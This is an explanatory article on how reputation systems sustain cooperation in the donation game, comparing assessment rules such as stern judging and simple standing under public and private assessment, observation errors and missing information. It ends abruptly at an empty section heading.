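# Centralised and decentralised reputation among autonomous agents, and how well it works when agents see only part of what happens

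## What does a reputation system do, and which parts of it can be decentralised?

A reputation system gathers information about how agents have behaved and passes it to others, who use it to decide how to treat those agents. Star ratings in an online marketplace are a reputation system, and so is village talk about who repays loans. The agents may be people, firms or programs that act on their own. In all these cases, an agent that will never meet its partner again has nothing to lose by treating it badly, unless somebody the agent will meet later finds out.

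Reputation can sustain cooperation because third parties reward agents who helped others. Game theorists and biologists call this indirect reciprocity. Direct reciprocity, where the same two agents meet repeatedly and repay each other in kind, relies on each agent's own memory. Indirect reciprocity requires judgements to pass from agents who saw an act to those who did not. A central body can pass them on, the agents can do it themselves, or they can share the work. Much of the classic theory did not need to specify who does this, because it assumed that everyone learns of every act and agrees on what it means.

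### The donation game

The standard model is very small. One agent, the donor, may pay a cost c to give another agent, the recipient, a larger benefit b. Refusing costs nothing and gives nothing. The literature calls helping "cooperation" and refusing "defection". Take b = 5 and c = 1, values at which Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, ran simulations. A donor who helps ends up with −1, and a donor who refuses ends up with 0. If two agents each get one turn as donor towards the other, their payoffs look like this:

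| | The other helps | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| You help | 4 | −1 |
| You refuse | 5 | 0 |

Refusing yields 1 more in either column, so it dominates, although both agents would prefer the 4 each they get when neither refuses to the 0 each they get when both do. Trial and error does not change this for reinforcement learners, which are programs that adjust their behaviour to the rewards they receive. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that mutual refusal is the only best-response equilibrium of the one-shot game for such learners, however much they experiment.

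With reputation, an agent that refuses to help may receive less help later. Suppose the population consists of discriminators, agents that help those they consider good and refuse those they consider bad. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) shows that a good label is then worth exactly b, the benefit of being helped once, if a donor's new label does not depend on its old one. Intuitively, a label lasts until its owner's next turn as donor, and an agent that is equally likely to be donor or recipient in any round will, on average, be a recipient once before that turn. So if helping takes 1 from the donor and gives the recipient 5, the donor can give up 1 to protect a label worth 5, provided that helping is what earns the good label.

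### Judging the act, or judging it in context

Whether it does depends on the assessment rule, which an observer uses to turn an act into a good or bad reputation. The donor decides whether to help using an action rule, based on the reputations it knows. Papers in this field often use "social norm" to mean sometimes the assessment rule alone and sometimes both rules, as in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021).

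Three assessment rules come up again and again. *Image scoring* looks at the act alone. *Simple standing* and *stern judging* also take account of whom the donor was dealing with. The table gives the donor's new reputation in each case, following the coding in *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?*

| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
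| Helped a good recipient | good | good | good |
| Helped a bad recipient | good | good | bad |
| Refused a good recipient | bad | bad | bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | bad | good | good |

Image scoring goes wrong in the bottom row. Say Dan refuses everyone, and everyone rates him bad. Ana, a discriminator, draws Dan as her recipient and refuses him, as a discriminator should. An observer who uses image scoring marks Ana down for refusing. Ben, another discriminator, then meets Ana, sees her bad rating, refuses her and is marked down too, so one defector has led to two well-behaved agents losing their good reputations.

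The problem gets worse if Ana thinks ahead. She does better by helping Dan, because she gives up 1 to keep a label worth 5. Once discriminators reason like this, Dan receives gifts like anybody else without ever giving any. Schmid and colleagues trace the instability of image scoring to an inconsistency in the rule, which requires agents to refuse help to those with bad reputations and then punishes them for refusing.

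Geng and colleagues report a setting in which discriminators are stable under image scoring if γq > c/b, where γ is the weight a learner puts on the next round's payoff relative to this one's and q is the chance of seeing a partner's reputation. With b = 5 and c = 1, γq only has to exceed 0.2. But in that part of their study the agents always refuse bad recipients and learn only how to treat good ones. They can't help a bad recipient to protect their own reputation, as Ana could by helping Dan, so the result does little to defend image scoring against that problem.

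Under simple standing or stern judging, Ana keeps her reputation. The two rules differ only when a donor helps a bad recipient, which stern judging condemns and simple standing does not. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), who named the rule in *Stern-Judging*, attribute its success to its lack of ambiguity: in every encounter one move is good and the other bad, and one good move is enough to restore anyone's reputation. They simulated 64 tribes of 64 agents. Each tribe used one assessment rule, and victorious tribes gradually imposed theirs on the tribes they beat. Stern judging prevailed across a range of benefits and several kinds of conflict, even though more elaborate rules were available. The simulations assumed that a single witness judged each act and that the verdict reached the whole tribe without distortion, which matters a good deal when agents see only part of what happens.

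People seem to judge in roughly this way, though the evidence is patchy. In *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, Tateishi and Imada (2026) asked 604 participants in Japan to rate hypothetical donors from 0 to 100, with no money at stake. Donors who refused a good recipient scored lower than donors who refused a bad one. Tateishi and Imada also review earlier experiments. In one, participants treated defectors the same whether or not they could see whom those defectors had refused. In another, people who helped conditionally judged by the act alone about twice as often as by both the act and its recipient.

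### The leading eight, and why they are not enough

Stern judging and simple standing belong to a larger family called the *leading eight*. Ohtsuki and Iwasa found it by searching every rule that uses up to three pieces of information: the donor's act, the recipient's reputation and the donor's own previous reputation. Each piece takes two values, so there are eight situations to assess and 2⁸ = 256 possible assessment rules. An action rule covers four pairings of reputations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible action rules. Of the 4,096 combinations of assessment and action rules, only the leading eight keep cooperation stable against every alternative action rule, as *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) explains.

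Glynatsi and colleagues list what the eight have in common. Good donors help good recipients and stay good, and anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad. A good donor can refuse a bad recipient and stay good, and a bad donor can become good again by helping a good recipient. These principles leave two cases open. A good donor who helps a bad recipient may stay good or become bad, which gives two options. When a bad donor meets a bad recipient, helping can earn either label and so can refusing, which gives four options and eight combinations in all. The best action in this last case depends on the labels that helping and refusing earn. Image scoring is not one of the eight because it labels a good donor bad for refusing a bad recipient.

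"Stable" has a precise sense here. A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if, once everyone uses it, no rare alternative can outperform it. Glynatsi and colleagues reduce this to one comparison, made separately for each pairing of donor and recipient reputations. Write R(C) and R(D) for the probability of a good label after helping and after refusing, and Δv for the long-run value of a good label over a bad one. Where the action rule prescribes help, stability requires

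$$[R(C) - R(D)]\,\Delta v > c$$

and where it prescribes refusal, the inequality has to run the other way. Try it on stern judging with our numbers. Towards a good recipient the left side is (1 − 0) × 5 = 5, more than 1, so helping is right. Towards a bad recipient it is (0 − 1) × 5 = −5, less than 1, so refusing is right. Image scoring gives 5 in both cases, and therefore tells a self-interested discriminator to help Dan.

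Mistakes do surprisingly little harm in this setting. If observers assign the wrong label with probability μ, donors who mean to help fail to do so with probability μₑ, and refusals pass for help with probability ε, then stern judging and simple standing are both stable whenever

$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{1}{(1-2\mu)(1-\mu_e)(1-\varepsilon)}$$

If all three error rates are 5%, the benefit needs to be only about 1.23 times the cost. When labelling errors are the only errors and occur 5% of the time, 95% of a population of discriminators have good labels at any moment under stern judging, so they help each other 95% of the time.

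The proof of stability assumes a shared judge, which limits how widely the result applies. When a label is wrong, all agents hold the same wrong label. A rare dissenter can change only its own action rule and cannot judge differently from the rest because, as Glynatsi and colleagues explain, individuals do not control the assessment rule.

Even with a perfect judge, universal refusal passes the stability test under every assessment rule, as Glynatsi and colleagues point out. If nobody ever helps, no one acts on reputations, so a good label brings no benefit and Δv is zero. The left side of the inequality is then zero in every situation, which is below c, so refusing is always the best reply.

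The change that reputation makes is easiest to see in payoffs. Take stern judging without errors and compare a lone agent with the population around it, counting one turn as donor and one as recipient:

| | Everyone else discriminates | Everyone else refuses |
|---|---|---|
| You discriminate | 4 | −0.5 |
| You refuse | 0 | 0 |

The −0.5 arises because the lone discriminator helps agents with good labels and gets nothing back. Even in a population of refusers, about half the agents have good labels at any moment, since under stern judging, refusing a bad agent earns one.

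Refusing is no longer the best choice regardless of what others do. Each agent now does best by behaving as the others do, so the dilemma has become a coordination problem. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares the result to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone, but a hunter who goes after the stag without a partner gets nothing.

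In a mixed population under the same rule, discriminators always carry good labels and receive help more often than refusers do. This extra help outweighs what they give up by helping only when they make up more than c/b of the population, here one in five. Below that threshold their share shrinks, so a good assessment rule can sustain cooperation, but something else has to bring discriminators up to the threshold first.

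### Four things that "centralised" can mean

Everything so far assumes *public assessment*, meaning that all agents hold the same opinion of any given agent. A central authority is one way to produce it. Schmid and colleagues describe an authority that assigns the donor a new reputation, which the whole population adopts. Such an authority is a *central scorekeeper*. Pacheco and colleagues instead assume that an ordinary tribe member happens to be watching and that the verdict spreads to everyone through talk. The mathematics of the labels is the same in both cases, but the institutions have little in common, so it helps to separate four questions that the word "centralised" combines.

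The most obvious part to decentralise is judging. The judge can be one body, a different witness each time, or every observer for itself. In the last arrangement, called *private assessment*, each agent forms its own opinion of every other, so two agents can hold different opinions of a third.

Reputation systems also differ in whether all the judges use one rule. Hilbe and colleagues study observers who apply the same assessment rule and still reach different verdicts, so a common rule does not guarantee a common opinion. Anastassacos and colleagues compare two versions of their model. In the "top-down" version, which they call semi-centralised, one fixed rule applies to everybody. In the "bottom-up" version, each agent may use any of the sixteen rules that consider only the act and the recipient's reputation. Pacheco and colleagues assume that members of a tribe learn a common rule through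 education. They warn that their model would break down otherwise, because an agent who adopts a witness's verdict has to trust the rule the witness used.

A reputation system can store its record in a single database or in many separate memories. In the model of Hilbe and colleagues, every agent keeps a private list of whom it considers good and bad, and no master copy exists.

The last question is who can read the record, which is separate from where the record is stored. A blacklist in one database may be readable only by its owner, and a reputation that exists only in people's memories may be common knowledge. In Geng and colleagues' model, an agent sees its partner's reputation with some probability and otherwise gives the partner the benefit of the doubt.

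Three familiar systems differ on these questions. The peer-to-peer network in the table is the simplest kind, in which machines trade files or services directly, without a central server run by a company.

| | Who judges | One rule? | Where the record sits | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online marketplace | Each buyer, after a purchase | A common scale, but buyers decide what deserves a low mark | The operator's database | Every visitor, as far as the operator allows |
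| Village | Whoever saw the act | Largely, through upbringing | Villagers' memories | Whoever hears the talk |
| Peer-to-peer network | Each machine, from its own dealings | Only if all run the same software unaltered | On each machine | That machine, and any peers it chooses to tell |

The marketplace is the usual example of a centralised reputation system. Pacheco and colleagues contrast its electronic databases with the older method of spreading reputations by language. Storage and access are centralised, but the judging is highly decentralised. Thousands of buyers each report on a transaction that nobody else witnessed, and the operator mostly adds up their reports.

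A village has no database, but it can come close to public assessment if its members grow up learning the same rule and if gossip (passing on opinions about absent third parties) travels fast and accurately. The peer-to-peer network is the only one of the three that may be decentralised on all four counts. A designer can still partly centralise it without adding a server, for instance by shipping the same assessment rule to every machine.

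The theory behind the leading eight requires only part of this, namely a single assessment rule and a single opinion of each agent. It does not require one judge or one database, so we can ask whether agents could reach agreement by themselves.

### Not seen, misread, disputed

Agents seldom have the information that public assessment assumes they have. *Partial observability* means that they see only some acts or reputations, or see them with errors. Hilbe and colleagues distinguish three ways that observers with the same assessment rule can end up with different opinions of a donor.

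An observer who does not see an act keeps its old opinion, which may be out of date. Missing information can also affect the agent who has to act. In *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, Nakamura and Masuda (2011) stress the difference between a donor who does not know the recipient's reputation and must guess how to behave, and an observer who does not know it and must guess how to judge the donor. Earlier work had mostly considered only the donor's ignorance.

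An observer may also see the act but misread it, mistaking help for refusal or refusal for help. Some misreadings are innocent, but Glynatsi and colleagues note that a defector gains by passing off a refusal as help. Misreadings differ from failures of execution. If Ana intends to help but is unable to, observers who record a refusal have read the event correctly, even if the outcome is unfair to her.

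Both failures are common even when observation is fairly good. In their main simulations, Hilbe and colleagues let each bystander see an act with probability 0.9 and misread it with probability 0.05. A given bystander therefore sees the act and reads it correctly 85.5% of the time, and two given bystanders both do so about 73% of the time. In a population of 50, each act has 48 bystanders, and all 48 see it and read it correctly less than once in a thousand acts.

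The third failure can happen even when both observers see an action correctly. Suppose Ben thinks Dan is bad and Carla thinks Dan is good, perhaps because Carla missed something last week. Both correctly see Ana refuse Dan, and both apply stern judging. Ben concludes that Ana is good, and Carla concludes that she is bad. They now disagree about two agents instead of one, and they will also disagree about the next agent who helps or refuses Ana.

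How easily a disagreement about one agent spreads to others depends on the assessment rule, as the table of rules above shows. Under image scoring, observers ignore Dan's reputation when they judge Ana, so a disagreement about Dan cannot spread to her. Under simple standing, it spreads if Ana refuses to help Dan but not if she helps him, because helping earns her a good label whatever his reputation. Under stern judging, it spreads whether she helps or refuses. Considering the recipient's reputation lets observers excuse a justified refusal, but it also spreads disagreement from one agent to the next, which can reduce agreement over time when agents judge privately.

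A central scorekeeper removes this third failure, but it can still miss or misread acts like any other observer. Everyone receives the same mistakes, so Ben and Carla still agree about Ana even if she is given a bad label she did not earn. She may keep that label until her next turn as donor, losing one gift on average. For this kind of error, the stability condition required a benefit of only 1.23 times the cost.

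## What happens to cooperation when each agent judges for itself?

Without a central scorekeeper, an observer's mistake leaves only that observer with a wrong opinion, rather than the whole population. But the observer then uses that opinion when it judges others.

Suppose that everyone in a population, including Ana, Ben and Carla, thinks well of each other and uses stern judging. Ben helps somebody, but Ana misreads the act as a refusal and now considers him bad. Carla still considers Ben good and helps him. Ana sees this act correctly, but she considers Carla bad for helping a bad agent. Later Ana has the chance to help Ben and refuses. Everyone else still considers Ben good, so they consider Ana bad for refusing him. Ana misread only Ben's first act, and the later judgments of Carla and Ana came from accurate observation and a correctly applied rule.

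### One mistake and no others

Hilbe and colleagues worked out what happens after such a disagreement if everyone uses the same rule, every agent sees every later act and nobody errs again. The agents other than Ana then keep agreeing with each other, so it is enough to track whom Ana considers good and what the others think of Ana.

Under stern judging, the number of agents, including Ana, about whom Ana and the others agree starts at N − 1 in a population of N, because they disagree only about Ben. Any act that changes this number is equally likely to raise or lower it by one. This is the gambler's ruin problem from probability theory, in which two players bet one coin at a time on fair flips until one of them has all the money. The population starts one step from full agreement and reaches it with probability 1 − 1/N. With probability 1/N it reaches the opposite extreme, where Ana considers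 everyone else bad and everyone else considers her bad.

The population cannot leave that state, because the others approve of each other for refusing Ana, while Ana, who considers herself good, takes each refusal as further proof that they are bad. Hilbe and colleagues describe this as two groups that completely disagree, although one has a single member. In a population of 50, one misreading in fifty would lead to this state. Of the other seven leading eight rules, one carries the same risk, two carry a negligible risk and four always recover. Larger splits are also possible. In their 2021 study of generosity, Schmid and colleagues cite work in which populations break into groups that approve of their own members and disapprove of outsiders.

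Recovery time probably matters more than the small chance of a permanent split. If one donor acts per round, a population of 50 that uses stern judging takes an average of 175 rounds to return to full agreement, when it does return. With simple standing it takes between 49 and 57. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, which replaces the two labels with a continuous scale, also traces the differences in recovery speed to how observers judge a good donor who helps a bad recipient. Under simple standing, Carla would have kept her good reputation with Ana, and Ana's mistake about Ben would have spread no further that time.

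In practice, there will not be that many rounds without errors under either rule, because about two of the 48 bystanders misread each act at the observation and error rates in Hilbe and colleagues' main simulations.

### A steady trickle of mistakes

If every agent is a discriminator that uses stern judging, we can calculate where the population settles when observers keep making mistakes. In this calculation, g is the share of all opinions that are good, and e is the probability that an observer assigns the opposite of the label the rule requires.

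Consider a donor and an observer who both think the recipient is good. The donor helps, and the observer approves. If both think the recipient is bad, the donor refuses, and again the observer approves. If they disagree about the recipient, the donor does the opposite of what the observer thinks right, and the observer disapproves. So an observer who makes no error judges the donor good exactly when the two agree about the recipient. With a as the probability that they agree,

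$$g = (1-e)\,a + e\,(1-a)$$

Under public assessment they always agree, so a = 1 and g = 1 − e. If their opinions are independent, they agree when both think the recipient good or both think the recipient bad, which has probability

$$a = g^2 + (1-g)^2$$

Putting this into the first equation and rearranging gives

$$2g - 1 = (1-2e)\,(2g-1)^2$$

One solution is g = 1/2. Any other solution needs 2g − 1 to equal 1/(1 − 2e). When e is between 0 and 1/2, that value is greater than 1, so g would also have to be greater than 1, which is impossible for a share. A second solution, g = 1, exists only when e = 0, so full agreement requires observers who never make a mistake.

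Since every agent is a discriminator, g is also the rate of cooperation. With e = 0.01, cooperation is 99% under public assessment and 50% with independent opinions. More accurate observers do not help much when opinions are independent, since cooperation is still 50% with e = 0.0001.

Cooperation is at half its full level, but the opinions behind it carry no information. With b = 5 and c = 1 again, and one turn each as donor and recipient, a discriminator in this population gives help half the time and receives it half the time, for an average payoff of 2. An agent that refuses everyone averages 2.5, because it never gives help but still looks good to the half of observers who think badly of whomever it refused.

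Independence is a strong assumption, because agents who have watched the same acts will often hold the same opinions. Glynatsi and colleagues point to recent work that covers independent, partly shared and fully shared opinions in one framework. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, dropped the assumption with a model in which every agent watches every act but makes its own errors in judging it. They credit Uchida and Sasaki with the earlier finding that, under stern judging, an agent is considered good by half the population on average. They show that about half the population considers each individual agent good, whatever the error rates.

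We can see why by following one act. Suppose 90% of the population considers the recipient good, and observers assign the wrong label 10% of the time. If the donor helps, 82% approve, made up of most of that 90% and a few of the others who approve by mistake. If the donor refuses, 18% approve. Either way, the population is less united about the donor than it was about the recipient. When another agent later decides whether to help this donor, opinion about that agent will be even more divided. Stern judging has no step that restores unanimity, so opinion about every agent drifts towards an even split. More accurate observers slow the drift but don't change where it ends. When e = 0.01, each act closes only 2% of the remaining distance to an even split.

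The other rules produce different patterns of reputation. Under image scoring, nearly everyone sees the same half of the agents as good and the other half as bad, because an agent's label depends only on whether it last helped or refused. *Shunning*, a harsher variant of stern judging, labels an agent bad for any act towards a bad recipient, and under it a majority thinks badly of each agent.

Simple standing produces the highest average of the four, but also a small group of outcasts. With 10% misjudgement and no failures of execution, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's formulas put about 82% of agents in a class that 90% of observers consider good. About another 8% are considered good by only 18% of observers. These are mostly agents like Ana, who refuse to help a recipient they sincerely consider bad but most others consider good, so nearly everyone judges the refusal unjustified. They can regain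 a good reputation by helping the next time they are donors, because under simple standing everyone who judges correctly approves of anyone who helps.

### Which of the leading eight survive

A high average opinion is of little use if agents who refuse everyone can still take over. Hilbe and colleagues tested whether they can by letting agents change strategy. In each simulation, agents chose among three strategies: one of the leading eight, helping everyone, and refusing everyone. After reputations had time to settle, one agent at a time compared its payoff with that of another agent chosen at random. The better the other agent was doing, the more likely the first was to copy its strategy. Very occasionally, an agent tried a strategy at random.

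The table gives each rule's verdicts in the cases where the leading eight differ, along with the results for that rule. The two columns on opinions come from a population of 90 split equally among the three strategies. The last column comes from the evolutionary simulations, with 50 agents, b = 5 and c = 1.

| Rule | Good donor helps bad | Bad donor helps bad | Bad donor refuses bad | Users of the rule who look good to each other | Refusers who look good to them | Share of time the rule prevails |
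|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | good | good | bad | 88% | 8% | 30% |
| L2, consistent standing | bad | good | bad | 57% | 10% | 89% |
| L3, simple standing | good | good | good | 90% | 31% | 0.5% |
| L4 | good | bad | good | 87% | 31% | 0.1% |
| L5 | bad | good | good | 65% | 42% | 0.5% |
| L6, stern judging | bad | bad | good | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| L7, staying | good | bad | bad | 86% | 5% | 24% |
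| L8, judging | bad | bad | bad | 0% | 0% | 50%, with no help given |

Simple standing, L4, L5 and stern judging hardly ever prevail. These rules give a bad agent a good label for refusing another bad agent. Refusers therefore regain good reputations whenever they meet each other, which happens more often as their numbers grow. Once everyone refuses, every other strategy has less than a one in a thousand chance of taking over.

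Agents recognise refusers better under L1 and staying, but the population cycles between strategies. Agents who help everyone do slightly better than those who follow the rule, so they spread. Refusers then exploit them, until rule-followers can return. Refusers are the majority for most of each cycle. Under staying, nobody ever helps if all agents start with bad reputations, because a bad agent can redeem itself only by helping a good one.

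Consistent standing is in use for the most time by a clear margin, but its results are still rather disappointing. Its users think well of each other only 57% of the time in the mixed population, and average cooperation rarely exceeds 65%. Even when everyone sees every act, cooperation among its users drops below 70% once observers misread more than 5% of acts. Its lead also depends on having few competing strategies. At benefits between about 1.5 and 5 times the cost, its users can keep out both refusers and unconditional helpers, but a variant can invade if it differs only in labelling a good donor bad for refusing a bad recipient.

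A strategy's time in use can be misleading. Agents that use Judging, for example, end up considering everyone bad, so they behave just like refusers, and the two are equally common in the population.

Hilbe and colleagues varied the benefit of helping, the error rate and the chance of seeing an act, and cooperation typically stayed below 70%. Cooperation rises if agents experiment more, and it peaks when 1% to 10% of strategy updates are random. At those rates, agents that follow the L1 or staying rule can coexist with unconditional helpers for long periods.

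### The case for simple standing

Simple standing prevails 0.5% of the time in these simulations, but Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, identify it as the most promising rule under private assessment. They again assumed that all agents watch the same act and judge it independently, but now each agent could use any of the sixteen rules that consider only the act and the recipient's reputation. All agents were discriminators. A rule counted as evolutionarily stable if none of the other fifteen could invade a population that used it.

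Three rules can pass. One labels everyone bad, so its users never help. It passes at every error rate and benefit. Shunning passes only in a narrow range of conditions, and a population that uses it helps only about as often as observers make mistakes. Simple standing passes over a much wider range, which grows as observers become more accurate. When the error rate e is small, its users help each other in roughly 1 − 2e of encounters, or about 90% when observers misjudge 5% of acts. Stern judging never passes, however rare the mistakes are.

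With 10% misjudgement, simple standing is stable when the benefit of help is three times its cost, but not when it is 1.1 times or 20 times. When the benefit is too small, users of image scoring invade. When it is too large, agents who consider everyone good can invade, presumably because they never make the mistaken refusals that create outcasts, and because a good reputation is then worth much more than the cost of the extra help. A population of such agents has no defence against refusers.

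Fujimoto and Ohtsuki argue that simple standing succeeds because it tolerates helping, which stops enough disagreements from spreading to keep opinions informative. When 5% of judgements are wrong, most agents that use simple standing look good to about 95% of the population, and most that refuse to help look good to about 10%. Under stern judging, both figures are 50%.

Simple standing is stable in Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's study but nearly absent in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute this to the difference between their deterministic test of stability and the chance-driven process in the simulations. Their test starts with a whole population using simple standing and checks whether a small group of newcomers does better. The simulations continue through every chance takeover, including periods of universal refusal, from which simple standing almost never recovers.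 Hilbe and colleagues also found a small set of combinations of benefit and error rate at which the rule resists both refusers and unconditional helpers.

The two results are consistent. Simple standing can protect existing cooperation if the benefit is in the right range and everyone sees what happens, but it is poor at starting cooperation or restoring it after a collapse.

### Keeping a score instead of a label

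When agents label each other only as good or bad, a single misreading can make an observer relabel a good agent as bad. One remedy is to let opinions change gradually. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) had each agent keep a private score, from −5 to 5, for every other agent. An act that the assessment rule labels good adds one point, and a bad act subtracts one. An observer treats agents with a score of zero or more as good when deciding whether to help them or how to judge those who deal with them.

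If Ana had Ben at 3 before she misread him, she now has him at 2. She still considers him good, still approves of Carla for helping him and still helps him herself. The misreading has no further consequences unless several more follow it before Ben's good acts bring his score back up. (An observer who waits to judge until it has seen several acts gets some of the same protection.)

With the same error rate, observation rate and payoffs as in the earlier simulations, L1, consistent standing and staying each prevailed more than 80% of the time, and cooperation reached almost 90%. Cooperation stayed above 80% when observers misread 10% of acts. Judging, under which nobody had previously helped, prevailed almost 70% of the time and supported a good deal of cooperation.

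Populations also recover from disagreements faster when agents use scores instead of two labels. Under stern judging with two labels, a population of 50 needed about 3.5 rounds per member to recover from one disagreement. Schmid and colleagues found that recovery with scores takes about 1.3 rounds per member, and that in large populations it typically happens before anyone has refused help because of the disagreement.

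Stern judging still fails to evolve, even though disagreements heal faster and its users think well of each other once they keep scores. Simple standing, L4 and L5 also fail. Scores filter out random errors, but the good labels that refusers earn from each other under these four rules are systematic. Schmid and colleagues therefore add a condition to those that define the leading eight, that a bad agent must never earn a good label by refusing another bad agent. Only L1, consistent standing, staying and judging meet it.

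Scores also protect undeserved reputations. An agent with a score of 5 can refuse six deserving recipients before an observer starts to consider it bad, and it keeps receiving help in the meantime. Consistent with this, Schmid and colleagues found that a middle number of grades works best. A scale with only three grades was worse than plain labels for consistent standing, whose share of the time fell from 89% to 46%.

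The other drawback is that the model requires every agent to use the same range of scores and the same threshold between good and bad. The exact threshold hardly matters, since any value from −2 to 4 gave similar results, but all the agents shared the same value each time. Agents judge and keep records entirely in private, but the scale is as centralised as any shared rule. The results do not show how well scores work when each agent sets its own threshold.

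### Forgiving more often

Another approach is to be lenient. Under direct reciprocity, occasionally overlooking a refusal can keep a single mistake from setting off a long run of retaliation. In 2021, Schmid and colleagues tested whether leniency also helps the leading eight. They compared generous observers, who sometimes give a good label where the rule requires a bad one, with generous donors, who sometimes help where the rule requires them to refuse.

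Judging more generously backfired every time. In a mixed population with 5% misreadings, users of L1 considered 11.6% of their own kind bad. When they pardoned 5% of the acts they should have condemned, this share rose to 12.5%, and the share of refusers they considered good rose from 7.5% to 13.9%. In the evolutionary simulations, refusers rose from 65.8% to 78.6% of the population.

Pardons lead to more bad opinions of decent agents because each pardon is private. If Ana forgives Dan and nobody else does, she creates the same disagreement as if she had misread his behaviour. When Ben refuses to help Dan, Ana thinks badly of Ben, even though he did what everyone else thinks he should.

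Generosity in acting avoids this problem because others can see it. Under L1, helping earns a good label whoever the recipient is, so when Ana helps Dan out of generosity, the observers do not disagree about it. As a result, L1 users' bad opinions of each other fell slightly, from 11.6% to 10.9%. But Dan gets help he has not earned, and this outweighed the gain, so the share of refusers rose from 65.8% to 67.0%. Only staying benefited, with its share rising from 24.3% to 27.4%, and even then most of the population refused. Consistent standing did best without either kind of generosity.

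Schmid and colleagues convincingly explain why forgiveness works between two partners but fails here. Between partners, a donor who forgives loses only c. Under many of the leading eight, the donor can also lose its reputation, since some observers will think the recipient did not deserve help. Generosity does, however, help stabilise cooperation under image scoring, where anyone who helps earns a good label.

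### Acting on what observers think

The last remedy is a strategy that Krellner and Han named "pleasing", in which a donor acts on what the observers think of the recipient instead of on its own opinion. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki list it among several mechanisms that help cooperation by aligning opinions.

Their model of a single act also implies that pleasing should succeed under simple standing if donors somehow know the majority opinion and follow it. Under simple standing, an agent becomes an outcast by refusing somebody whom most others like. A pleasing donor never does this because it helps every recipient whom the majority considers good, and with the same 10% rate of misjudgement, 90% of observers approve. If everyone behaves this way, all agents keep the approval of 90% of observers and always receive help, whereas discriminators who follow their own opinions help about 82% of the time.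 Agents who refuse a popular recipient still stand out, because most observers disapprove.

Under stern judging, pleasing delays the loss of consensus but doesn't prevent it, because observers make errors. A donor who helps a recipient with 90% approval gets 82% approval. The next donor, who helps that one, gets 76%, and the one after that gets 70%, even though each donor made the most popular choice available.

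Pleasing also requires an agent to set aside what it knows. If Dan has fooled most of the population but Carla has seen him refuse to help a good agent, she must still help him. Agents in these models also assess each other privately and don't share their opinions, so a donor who wants to please the observers must first find out what they think and trust their answers.

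## How much can agents fail to see before reputation stops working?

Missing information and disagreement usually occur together, but they do different kinds of damage. We can separate them by going back to public assessment. Suppose the agents who have an opinion of Dan all agree, but some of the agents he meets have no opinion of him.

### The basic threshold

Say a donor knows the recipient's reputation with probability q. Otherwise the recipient is a stranger, and the donor helps strangers. In a population of such discriminators everyone has a good label, so every agent always gives and always receives. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, each earns b − c. A lone defector has a bad label and pays nothing, but it still gets help from every donor that does not know it, which is worth (1 − q)b. Discriminators do better if

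$$b - c > (1-q)\,b, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > \frac{c}{b}$$

With b = 5 and c = 1, discriminators earn 4 and the defector earns 5(1 − q), so discriminators do better only if q, the chance that a donor recognises the recipient, is above 20%. This threshold is surprisingly low, because just above it a defector still gets help from almost four donors in five. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2015) traces the condition to a model from 1998. Geng and colleagues found the same condition for learners that value the next round as much as the present one.

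Keeping a single defector out is easier than getting cooperation started. In a mixed population that uses stern judging, discriminators do better than refusers only if they make up more than c/(qb) of the population. This assumes that observers don't know the recipient when the donor doesn't, and that they condemn anyone who refuses a stranger. The threshold is one in five with full knowledge, as before. It rises to two in five if donors know half of the recipients they meet, and to four in five if they know a quarter.

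The derivation also assumes that somebody with all the necessary information judges every act correctly, that the defector meets uninformed donors only by chance, and that no donor can tell whether anyone is watching.

### An unseen act costs less than an unknown reputation

*Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) compares two models of missing information. In the first, observers see only some acts, and a donor's reputation stays the same when nobody sees its act. In the second, observers judge every act, but the recipient's reputation is sometimes unavailable, and both the donor and the observer then treat the recipient as unknown.

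The conditions for stable cooperation are the same when some acts go unseen as when all are observed. If observers see one act in four, refusing a good recipient damages the donor's label only a quarter of the time, but that label lasts four times as long, so it is worth 20 instead of 5. The expected loss from refusing is a quarter of 20, which is still 5. Kim and Murase prove that the two effects also cancel for rules that take the donor's own reputation into account.

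When donors may not know a recipient's reputation, the threshold q > c/b applies again. Ohtsuki and colleagues attribute the difference to how defectors are treated. A defector whom donors fail to recognise repeatedly gets the benefit of the doubt. If nobody sees its latest refusal, however, it keeps its old bad label and goes on being refused help until somebody sees it do something good.

The cancellation depends on agents staying around long enough for a label to pay off. Suppose that in each round an agent gives once and receives once, and then stays for another round with probability s. A label earned now starts to count in the next round. Helping a good recipient then pays only if the share of acts that observers see is greater than

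$$\frac{(1-s)\,c}{s\,(b-c)}$$

With s = 0.9 and our usual payoffs, this is 0.1/3.6, or just under 3%. So when agents come and go, observation can be too rare for reputation to work, but the minimum is far below the 20% required for knowing reputations.

Refusing strangers instead of helping them doesn't lower the 20% threshold for stable cooperation. A good label still makes a difference only with donors who recognise its owner, so protecting it is still worth qb. But donors now help only recipients they recognise, so average payoffs fall from b − c to q(b − c). If donors recognise half of the recipients they meet, average payoffs halve.

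### When the donor knows something the observer does not

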